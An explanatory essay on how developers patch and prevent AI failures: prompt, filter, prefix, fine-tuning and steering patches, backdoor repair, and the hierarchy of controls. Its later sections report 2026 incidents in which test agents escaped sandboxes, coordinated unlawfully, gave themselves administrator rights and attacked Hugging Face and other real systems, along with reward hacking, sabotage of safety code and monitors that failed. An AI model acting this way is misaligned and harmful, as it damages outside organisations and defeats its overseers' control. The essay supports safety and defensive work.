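Developers can correct a model with a patch, a narrow change to a deployed system meant to stop one observed kind of harmful output. A patch can take effect within minutes or hours and lasts until somebody removes it or another change undoes it, whereas feedback to workers acts slowly and its effect fades once the feedback stops.

Suppose a customer tells the chatbot on a pharmacy's website that he is a nurse and asks for the largest dose of paracetamol he can give a child. The chatbot replies with twice the safe dose. The pharmacy has stopped the chatbot from answering dosage questions and wants to correct it before allowing them again.

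### Five kinds of patch

The simplest patch is an added instruction, such as a sentence in the pharmacy's system prompt telling the model to refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. Adding one takes minutes, so companies also use this patch in emergencies, but it may not override the model's training. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested a short safety instruction on three small models that they had trained to be too compliant. Without it, the models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 harmful requests. The instruction cut this to 28–57%. In a separate test with disguised requests, every attack succeeded with or without the instruction.

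A filter works from outside the model and can be as simple as a list of forbidden phrases, which an engineer can write in an hour. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) takes longer to build because the engineer has to collect examples to train it on. Filters let some harmful text through and block some harmless text, and the second error can be much more common. Suppose one question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of dangerous questions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

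A learned prefix resembles an added instruction, but nobody has to write it in words. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Engineers can put a few dozen artificial tokens before every request and train only their embeddings, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Arif and colleagues used 50 such tokens, with about 200,000 trainable numbers in total, or 0.003% of the size of the model. They first trained the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it favour those answers over the unpatched model's. Training took 1.7 hours and produced a file of less than 5 MB. The method requires a safer model to imitate, and it can make the patched model's answers less fluent or less varied.

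Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on good answers, written by an engineer, to questions it answered badly. Training only a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, can save time. In Arif and colleagues' comparison, an adapter with 40 million numbers took 2.3 hours to train and reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. The adapter added 24% to the computing time for each answer, while the prefix added 2.5%. Fine-tuning fails when the model learns the examples without the rule behind them, or when it learns to refuse requests it should answer. Because new weights can affect any answer, testing may take longer than training.

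The fifth kind of patch changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Engineers compare the activations that go with refusing and with complying, and the difference gives them a "refusal direction", r. While the model is answering, they add some of it to the activations h:

h′ = h + αr

This can be quick once the engineers have found r and a suitable strength α, because the weights don't change. Only someone with access to the running model's internals can do it. If α is too small, the harmful answers continue, and if it is too large, the model also refuses harmless requests.

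### Close variants and harmless lookalikes

A patch has to stop close variants of the failure without blocking harmless requests that look similar. For the pharmacy, a variant could be the same question in Spanish, with spelling mistakes or from a customer who claims to be a doctor. A harmless request could have the same form, such as a nurse asking for the largest plaster to put on a child's knee, or share the key words, such as a student asking why too much paracetamol damages the liver. A filter that blocks the word "paracetamol" would stop many of the variants, but it would also block harmless questions like the student's.

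In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around these two tests. They gave eight open models 15,314 harmful prompts from public datasets. They then used a classifier, a ranking and their own reading to select the 50 clearest failures from each model, for a total of 400 verified failures, mostly about weapons, cybercrime and fraud. Starting from real failures matters because there is nothing to repair if the model already refuses a request.

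For each failure, a language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of the original request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless lookalikes, half with the same form as the original and half with the same key words. Canesse and colleagues used these to test four ways of changing activations, first on four small models and then on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmful requests (the originals and their variants) that the models refused and the share of lookalikes that they did not refuse.

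| Method | When it pushes towards refusal | Small models: harmful refused | Small models: harmless answered | Llama 4 Scout: harmful refused | Llama 4 Scout: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | Never | 30.4% | 98.4% | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| AST | Always, with the same strength | 90.2% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | Only when the activations resemble those for harmful requests | 72.5% | 80.3% | 44.6% | 94.6% |
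| AdaSteer | With a strength that depends on the request | 85.3% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaSteer | With a push computed for each request and designed to vanish for harmless ones | 79.8% | 89.7% | 79.7% | 74.8% |

None of the methods did well on both tests. On the small models, AST stopped more harmful answers than any other method, but it also refused almost half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, including 72% of them on Gemma 3 4B. The pattern was almost the opposite on Llama 4 Scout, where AST was among the methods that refused the least and AlphaSteer refused the most. A developer therefore has to test a method on her own model instead of relying on someone else's results.

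The first row shows that the small models refused 30% of the harmful requests without any patch, although all of these requests were close to one that had caused a failure. An engineer who checks a patch by hand, rewording the original request once and getting a refusal, might therefore credit the patch when the new wording caused the refusal.

Canesse and colleagues also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers often use to check whether a change has damaged a model's general knowledge. Neither this exam nor the lookalike test can replace the other, because each can miss damage that the other detects. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.07 points on the exam, but the share of lookalikes it answered fell by 26 points. With AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B still answered almost 96% of the lookalikes but lost ten points on the exam.

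These results have limits. Ordinary customers would meet far fewer refusals than in the benchmark, because the model that wrote the lookalikes made them as close to harmful requests as it could. The scoring counts any answer to a lookalike as a success, even a useless one. Every method except AST had learned from hundreds of similar harmful requests before the test, far more than a developer with one complaint would have. The benchmark covers only one of the five kinds of patch, although the same two tests would suit the others.

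### What a learned prefix can do

Arif and colleagues' main experiment was about toxic language. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, 120 prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, and had it continue each one five times. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 92.5% without a patch to 18.3% with the learned prefix. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 45.7% to 45.1%.

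The two toxicity figures count prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. The share of continuations that were toxic can't be higher, and with the prefix it could be from 3.7% (if each of those prompts produced only one) to 18.3% (if all their continuations were toxic). In a second test, with 25 continuations per prompt, the prefix cut the rate of bad prompts from 99.2% to 12.5%. That is below the first test's 18.3%, although more continuations should make a toxic one more likely. In a third test, also with 25, the rate with the prefix was 43%. All three results show a large benefit, but its size is uncertain because they can't all describe the same prefix under the same conditions.

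The side effects varied between models. On Aya-23-8B the prefix reduced the rate from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score fell by more than five points. Such scores don't measure all the damage a patch can do. Another prefix, against gender bias, stopped Vicuna-7B from using gendered words, which had appeared in 31% of its sentences. But in two of the published examples, the patched model avoided the bias by ignoring what the prompt was about. One prompt was about a friend who likes grey and the other about a friend who likes collecting, and the model continued both with almost the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travelling.

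A third prefix made models refuse harmful requests, and the rate of unsafe answers fell to zero on all three models tested, even when attackers disguised their requests. The prefix did much better than the added instruction. However, Arif and colleagues measured only unsafe answers and fluency here, and a model that refused every request could score just as well on both. The experiment therefore shows that the prefix works on variants of harmful requests, but not whether models using it still answer harmless lookalikes.

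Patches can also undo one another. With the toxicity prefix alone, 43% of prompts still led to a toxic continuation. When Arif and colleagues trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the figure rose to 58%, and to 85% when they added training to refuse harmful requests. Averaging three separately trained prefixes gave 99%, no better than having no patch. A developer who adds a patch should therefore repeat the tests for every earlier patch.

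### One complaint and its cause

Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its chatbot on a correct answer to the nurse's question, and the chatbot now answers that question properly. But it may have given the dangerous answer because it treats anyone who claims to be a nurse as one. If so, the next customer who makes this claim and asks about sleeping pills may also get a dangerous answer.

In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this problem. They planted "backdoors" in models by training them on poisoned examples, so that a phrase such as "Current year: 2026" made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They then acted as a developer who receives one complaint, with a prompt and the harmful answer, and doesn't know that the phrase matters.

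Gao and colleagues tested 20 combinations of attack and task on Llama 3.1 8B. New harmful requests containing the trigger succeeded 91% to 99% of the time before any repair, and 78% to 99% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to fit the reported case and leave the trigger working elsewhere. The learned prefix, which Arif and colleagues hadn't designed for backdoors, did little better. With it, the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time in 17 of the 20 combinations.

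Patcher, their own method, first looks for the trigger. It measures how strongly the reported answer depends on each token of the prompt:

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and L is the negative log-likelihood of the reported harmful answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. A large Sᵢ means that a small change to token i would greatly change the probability of that answer. The program splits the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the suspected trigger.

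The second stage inserts the suspected trigger into 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them both with and without the trigger. It also penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on harmless requests and on harmful ones without the trigger. After this, at most 5% of attacks succeeded in any of the 20 combinations.

Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the examples containing the trigger, the patch did not extend to new cases, and 88% to 96% of attacks succeeded again. Without the penalties, the patch removed the model's backdoor but damaged its normal performance. Its accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from about 93% to 49%, no better than chance.

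Few ordinary failures have such a clear cause. In the main experiments, half of the training examples were poisoned, and the trigger was a short phrase with a powerful effect. A chatbot's tendency to trust people who say they are nurses probably depends on many expressions, which the scores might not single out. But the pharmacy can apply the same reasoning with simple experiments. It can remove the claim to be a nurse, then change the drug, then the patient's age, and repeat each version often enough to see which change makes the failure rarer. If the claim matters, the training examples should include many drugs and several professions.

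### Repairing how the model reads its input

Some failures come from how the software splits text into tokens. A "glitch token" is an entry in a model's vocabulary that makes the model behave oddly, often because it never properly learned the token's meaning in training. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". The model described a game about building forts when it received this as a single token, but correctly described a library of icons when it received the words "fort awesome" as ordinary tokens.

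The obvious repair for a glitch token, deleting the rule that joins the pieces into it, can break more tokens than it fixes. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, it repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the normal ones, raising the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary from 17.2% to 18.9%. The normal tokens broke because longer words depended on the same rules. On another model, for instance, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke up "Infrastructure".

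GlitchPatch makes a narrower change. For each known glitch token, a program tries other ways of writing the same text with normal tokens, and tests whether the model can then repeat the text, spell it and count its characters. It stores the best replacement in a table. When a request contains the glitch token, the software substitutes the replacement and changes nothing else. Across ten models, this repaired 85% of glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones.

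The repair also made the models safer. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the unpatched models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1%, and three existing methods reduced it to between 8.8% and 21.2%. Those three methods also repair glitch tokens, but they do so inside the model, by editing a token's embedding, training an adapter or correcting activations. The comparison therefore shows that a repair outside the model can work better than repairs of the same fault inside it. It does not show whether removing the cause works better than suppressing the behaviour, because it includes no method that simply trains the model to refuse.

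In HPI's terms, a glitch token is an error precursor, so a patch that replaces it is a small preventive action. The patch helps only with failures that involve such tokens, and some of the remaining 6.1% may have other causes. The table is also specific to one version of one model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any retraining. Building it took Tang and colleagues between 20 minutes and about two hours per model.

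### Can a list of fixes ever be complete?

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who patches each failure as it comes in may eventually run out of failures if the system has a limited job, but never will if the system can be asked to do anything.

The first half of the argument is close to a matter of definition. If an open domain keeps producing new kinds of failure that need different fixes, any finite list of fixes will leave some of them untouched. The second half is more useful and less certain. Arbuzov and colleagues define a bounded deployment by its tasks, input formats, users, knowledge sources, standards for a good answer, safety rules, length of work and period of time. An example is a system that reviews contracts from one jurisdiction. Within such limits, they assume that the number of kinds of failure seen after T failures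 grows no faster than

A + σ ln T

until it reaches a ceiling, the total number possible in that deployment. A and σ are constants that depend on the deployment. With their cautious estimate of σ = 1.85, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more would take about 220 times as many. The common kinds would therefore turn up early and the rest only slowly. In their planning formula, fixes for the five commonest of 17 kinds cover ln 5 ÷ ln 17, or 57%, of the errors that the model makes at hard decisions, where it is likelier to fail. Fixes for the ten commonest cover 81%.

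The evidence for this comes mainly from published catalogues of errors. One sorts the errors of 83 models into 17 categories. In another, two categories account for 86% of failures on a set of programming problems. But one of the two, "AssertionError", normally means only that a program ran and failed a check. Hundreds of different mistakes can produce it, and they may need different fixes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that such categories are a rough substitute for the real kinds of failure. A short list of categories may therefore reflect how coarsely the researchers sorted the errors.

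Logarithmic growth is also an assumption. As Arbuzov and colleagues admit, the usual mathematics for items with a few common types and many rare ones leads to a power law instead. If a company collects 100 times as many failures, logarithmic growth would add only eight or nine kinds, while a power law with an exponent of 0.5 predicts ten times as many kinds. The published catalogues give only totals, which aren't enough to tell which curve the growth followed. A company could find out by going through its own complaints in order and counting how many new kinds appear in each successive hundred.

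The theory also assumes that the deployment doesn't change, but the pharmacy will add products, its customers will ask about new drugs, and the developer will replace the model. Attackers are a harder problem because they look for whatever the list doesn't cover, whereas the catalogues consist largely of honest mistakes in mathematics, programming and similar work. Fixes also have to work together. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that the effects of fixes don't add up perfectly, but the learned prefixes that undid one another suggest the problem can be severe.

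A list that covers 81% of errors won't necessarily prevent 81% of the harm. If the list starts with the most common failures, it can leave out a rare one that kills somebody. The pharmacy should therefore put a fatal dosage error high on its list even if it has happened only once.

### When a patch is enough

A patch is a reasonable final response when the fault is narrow and the developer understands it. A glitch token is one example, because the developer can identify it, replace it and check that the replacement works. A false statement about the pharmacy's opening hours is another. The patch should also pass both tests, on variants and on lookalikes, and any remaining failures should be mild enough to tolerate until someone corrects them.

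The pharmacy's dosage error probably doesn't qualify. If the chatbot also gives nurses dangerous advice about other drugs, a patch for paracetamol fixes only one example of a wider fault. The patch may also make that fault harder to find, because once the complaints about paracetamol stop and the tests based on them pass, nobody has a reason to investigate the chatbot's trust in customers who claim a profession.

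A series of similar patches is the clearest warning sign. If the pharmacy has to patch paracetamol in March, ibuprofen in April and cough syrup in May, it should stop adding drugs to the list and investigate what the three failures have in common. The same applies if an old failure returns after a new patch, or if a patch works only by also blocking many harmless questions, since it may be responding to the wording of requests because it can't detect the danger.

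A severe failure can call for more than a patch, even when the fault looks narrow. For the agent that deleted a customer database, removing its permission to delete would be much better than a patch that stops 95% of wrongful deletions. The pharmacy can keep its patch and also have the chatbot take every dose from a table that a pharmacist has checked.

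## Changing the conditions of work, training and deployment

If a pharmacist's table supplies every dose, the pharmacy no longer has to trust its chatbot to get the number right. Safety specialists rank preventive measures largely by how little they depend on good behaviour. They call the ranking the hierarchy of controls, and it has five levels. At the chemical plant where an operator opened the wrong valve and spilled caustic solution, it would look like this, with the most reliable measures first:

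| Level | Meaning | At the tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Remove the hazard | Stop using caustic solution |
| Substitute | Replace it with something less dangerous | Use a milder cleaning agent |
| Engineer | Put a physical barrier between people and the hazard | Fit a lock that opens only the rinse-water valve |
| Instruct | Change rules, labels or training | Relabel the valves and add a second check |
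| Protect | Give people equipment that limits the injury | Hand out gloves and goggles |

The first three levels work without the operator deciding to use them. A lock, for example, works just as well when the operator is tired from several night shifts in a row. With labels and a good procedure, operators may still open the wrong valve once in 1,000 attempts. If 20 operators each drain a tank once a week, the plant can then expect about one spill a year (20 × 52 = 1,040 attempts).

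Someone still has to maintain the lock. The wall around the tanks was an engineering control too, and it failed after managers cancelled its monthly inspection. An engineering control therefore replaces about 1,000 decisions a year by hurried operators with a dozen by maintenance staff, who have more time to think. Lower-level controls such as goggles remain useful as a backup because they protect an operator's eyes if the lock breaks.

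### How well the ranking holds up in workplaces

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) compared the main kinds of workplace safety measure in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a Campbell systematic review. They searched for studies up to July 2015 and included 100, which covered 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 tracked the same outcome over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality, a quarter as moderate and the rest as low.

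| Intervention | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Larger than for other approaches, especially if nobody has to decide to use them |
| Several measures combined, at the level of the organisation or across levels | Moderate to strong, particularly with engineering controls |
| Laws and enforcement | Smaller, but they can reach very many workers |
| Better safety communication by leaders | Modest, over a short follow-up |
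| Coaching, feedback and safety training | Weaker, with training ineffective on its own |
| Physical training, such as stretching or strength exercises | None found |

The table uses words instead of numbers because the studies differed too much to put on a single scale. Dyreborg and colleagues pooled results statistically only where the studies were similar enough, and compared the others by judgement. They still conclude that there is strong evidence that measures aimed at a group or organisation are more effective than measures aimed at individuals.

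Engineering's advantage may come partly from targeting specific hazards. A machine guard addresses one known hazard, whereas many of the training programmes tried to reduce all injuries without addressing any particular hazard. A course on one specific danger might do better than the average course in the review. Dyreborg and colleagues describe the evidence for BBS as insufficient or limited, so its low place in the table doesn't show that a well-run programme fails. They put administrative controls, such as work rules, in the same uncertain group.

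Newer research hasn't clarified much. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), researchers at RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published since 2015. They found that the underlying studies were often poor, and that some measured what workers knew about safety without checking whether fewer got hurt. Twelve of the reviews dealt with education and training, 12 with protective equipment and reducing exposure, and only four with technology and engineering, so they add little about the measures that Dyreborg and colleagues found most effective.

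### Why hospitals keep prescribing training

Organisations often choose from the bottom of the hierarchy even after looking for systemic causes. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, studied 227 hospital investigations of serious events in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated the 1,137 recommendations on a US Department of Veterans Affairs scale that resembles the hierarchy of controls. For example, a connector that fits only the right tube is a strong action, a checklist is a medium one, and a new policy or training session is a weak one. They rated 8% of the recommendations strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the investigations produced no strong recommendation.

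*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 investigations conducted over eight years at one American academic medical institution. Training was the most common solution, at 20%, followed by changes to a process and reminders of existing policy. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated investigations.

Neither study shows that the weak actions failed. The scale only predicts how well an action will work, and nobody compared injuries after strong and weak actions. But most of these hospitals investigated the system and then went back to instructing the staff, which is less likely to prevent injuries if the prediction is even roughly right.

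Investigation teams have fairly ordinary reasons for recommending training. A team that investigates a drug error can usually order a training session itself, but needs somebody else's budget to replace 200 infusion pumps. The session can take place before the deadline for closing the case, and the attendance sheet proves that it was held. Training also seems to suit almost any cause. A hospital could counter this tendency by sending the findings to someone who controls the equipment budget, and by asking for a written reason whenever a team recommends nothing stronger than training.

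### A hierarchy for AI systems

A similar ranking is possible for AI systems, but only as an analogy. It rests on the same reasoning about decisions, but no body of comparative studies supports it. Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells failure analysis, recommends many of the same measures but doesn't rank them.

| Measure | Example | Whose good behaviour it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability or permission | An agent can read the customer database but not delete from it | Nobody's during the task |
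| Isolate the system | A test runs on computers with no route to the internet | Nobody's, unless the agent finds a way out |
| Repair training tasks that reward bad behaviour | Remove coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating | The model's, though bad behaviour becomes less likely |
| Add release checks and monitoring | A failed test blocks a launch, or an alert stops a run | That of staff who act on the result |
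| Instruct the model | The system prompt forbids access to outside systems | The model's, every time |

Removing a permission resembles eliminating a hazard, and isolating a system resembles fitting a machine guard. Correcting the training resembles substitution more loosely, in that it replaces a more dangerous model with a safer one. The release rules that OpenAI promised after GPT-4o flattered users belong on the fourth level, administrative controls.

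The analogy with industrial hazards fails in two places. An AI agent may try many ways around a barrier, which a caustic solution doesn't do. Isolation is therefore less dependable for a capable agent than a guard is for a conveyor belt, and a developer needs several barriers that don't fail for the same reason. Instructions may also deserve to rank higher than they do in a factory, because software can show them to the model every time.

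Moving up the list also reduces usefulness. An agent that isn't allowed to delete anything can't clean up a test database, so a company may have to allow deletion on the test system alone.

### Training conditions and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that uses tasks and rewards. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model that has to write working code might make the test program stop early and report success.

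MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when cheating succeeds in training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They first taught a model about ways to cheat, in one version by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also misbehaved in unrelated tests, cooperating with people who had harmful aims and pretending to share its developer's goals. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from one kind of misbehavior to many "emergent misalignment".

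Ordinary safety training afterwards helped only partly. It consisted of chat-style conversations, and the model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other measures were more effective:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that never learned to cheat didn't develop the wider problems.
- **More varied safety training.** This covered more situations than chat.
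- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, an instruction told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. Misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. A likely explanation is that it no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules.

In this terminology, the first and third measures are preventive because they change the conditions of training. The second is corrective because it trains the model to behave better in more kinds of situations. So the study is good evidence against narrow safety training, but weaker evidence that prevention generally works better than correction. Inoculation also does not stop the cheating, so a developer who wants code written without cheating still has to fix the tasks.

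How far the result extends is uncertain. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found some of the effect outside Anthropic's training. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned several cheats without becoming broadly misaligned. That experiment used reinforcement learning alone, so the preparation MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model may matter. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the concern that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it.

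*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later, more drastic test. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and interfered with its own scoring. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far. This supports the idea that bad tasks can produce dangerous agents, but flawed environments are far less concentrated in a normal training mix.

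By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments for the normal training mix faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system that runs them and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Some flawed ones still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In HPI's terms, the flawed tasks were error precursors, and producing them faster than anyone could review them was a latent organisational weakness.

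Anthropic also changed a model's training environments after noticing in February that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. A rollback alone would only have contained the problem, because the model would probably have learned the same habits again from the same tasks.

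### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. To measure what the models could do, it left out safeguards that are in the models its customers use. Agents found a way onto the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

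*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation organisation METR carried out with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had already tried a narrow repair. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to agents using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the company rebuilt the service over the next two days, removed a shared password and blocked the weakness that agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route and had built a new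 message board.

The repair closed one hole, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for others. The responders' leaders also didn't understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen an agent using one in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

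OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four faults in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence with seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. The company also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no such function. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

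The test had a similar flaw. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of them probably have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Difficulty might explain part of that gap, but the gap is still a strong reason to check that tasks are solvable before giving them to agents that rarely give up.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says that a primary driver was looking up solutions online. METR found that agents had worked out a way to produce the answers within hours, and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have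 removed the motive. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible would address it more directly, and OpenAI is now extending such rewards.

### Anthropic's incidents and its change of mind

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs, models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the answer.

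Anthropic judged at the time that this was more an operational failure than a failure of the model. It largely withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, which found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly to complete a task. The company also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

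The best evidence comes from reruns in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited what they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, continued its attack even when the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear limit in the instructions would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but less reliably with Mythos 5.

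Anthropic then compared models, much as investigators compare people in the substitution test. In a simulation of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. So the situation was dangerous for all three, and Mythos 5 performed worse. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real incident could differ.

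An employer who blames a worker protects the organisation's reputation. An AI company may instead be tempted to blame the test, because it sells the model and a misconfigured test is less embarrassing than a reckless product. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but its first account shows why outsiders should also examine such cases. METR has begun an independent investigation and, according to The Decoder, also wants investigators to be able to remove parts of the training data and measure how the behaviour changes.

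In August, Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to the incidents. The later assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during training. Adding training environments meant to teach good behaviour did reduce the biased reasoning, so this corrective measure seems to work even though the cause is unknown.

### Sorting the causes and remedies

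The two companies' findings can go into one table:

| What contributed | Where the cause lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated or took risks when they were stuck | Model behaviour | Reward agents that report a broken task or stop safely |
| Agents obeyed other agents without authority | Model behaviour | Train them to distrust such instructions |
| Training rewarded cheating and probing | Training conditions | Repair or remove the tasks |
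| Some test tasks had no known solution | Test conditions | Confirm that a solution exists |
| Instructions were false or set no limits | Test conditions | State what the agent may and may not access |
| Agents could reach the internet | Test conditions | Isolate the test and verify this before every run |
| Nobody was watching the runs live | Test conditions | Let a monitor block actions and alert staff |
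| Staff didn't stop the tests after early warnings | Organisation | Settle who must respond and who can stop a run |

Most of the rows in the table concern changes to conditions, which also offered the surest protection. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four of its incidents, including one from January that it found later. OpenAI had isolation in place, but the agents got through it, so the company is now adding separate barriers around each sandbox and each cluster of computers.

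Isolation isn't enough on its own, because some agents need the internet to do their work. In another test that summer, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Because the access was not a misconfiguration, the remedy has to involve the model's behaviour, its instructions or a monitor that stops it.

In OpenAI's preliminary follow-up tests, the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. The tests don't show how much of the drop came from the prompt's instructions and how much from the software. A hundredfold reduction might still have left seven attackers out of 700, and a single agent can share what it finds with all the others. Anthropic advises testers to write limits as instructions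 ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim that turns out to be false can make an agent doubt that anything around it is real.

Monitoring also looks promising, with some reservations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had improved those monitors by studying this incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but that another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. That monitor accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated, so it did not act as an independent barrier.

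Both companies also paused some of their training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. A pause only contains the problem unless the company uses the time to change something. Anthropic used its pause to build a monitor for those environments, and kept some of them closed until staff could review them by hand.

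OpenAI had to stop training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out before it resumed training on 1 October. The second incident suggests that the August work had left gaps, though it doesn't show whether the barriers added then limited the damage.

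### The case against prevention first

The most obvious objection is cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by an estimated 20%, and that its new security standards have caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began before its incidents came to light. A small company that runs one chatbot could not do anything similar.

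Delay also creates safety risks. Tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic exist to reveal dangerous abilities before a release, and nobody is measuring those abilities while the tests are on hold. OpenAI prioritized its safety and alignment work in the move to secure computers, presumably because the restrictions were delaying that work too. If only one developer slows down, its competitors may release similar models with less care.

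Large changes can also introduce new faults. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. A model that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it during training may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says that it modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this. At the chemical plant, a new lock could jam when someone has to drain a tank quickly in an emergency.

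These are good reasons to test a preventive change and introduce it gradually, but weaker reasons to leave a known cause in place, because narrow fixes also have drawbacks. OpenAI's repair in early July took two days, and the attack that followed led to weeks of lost work.

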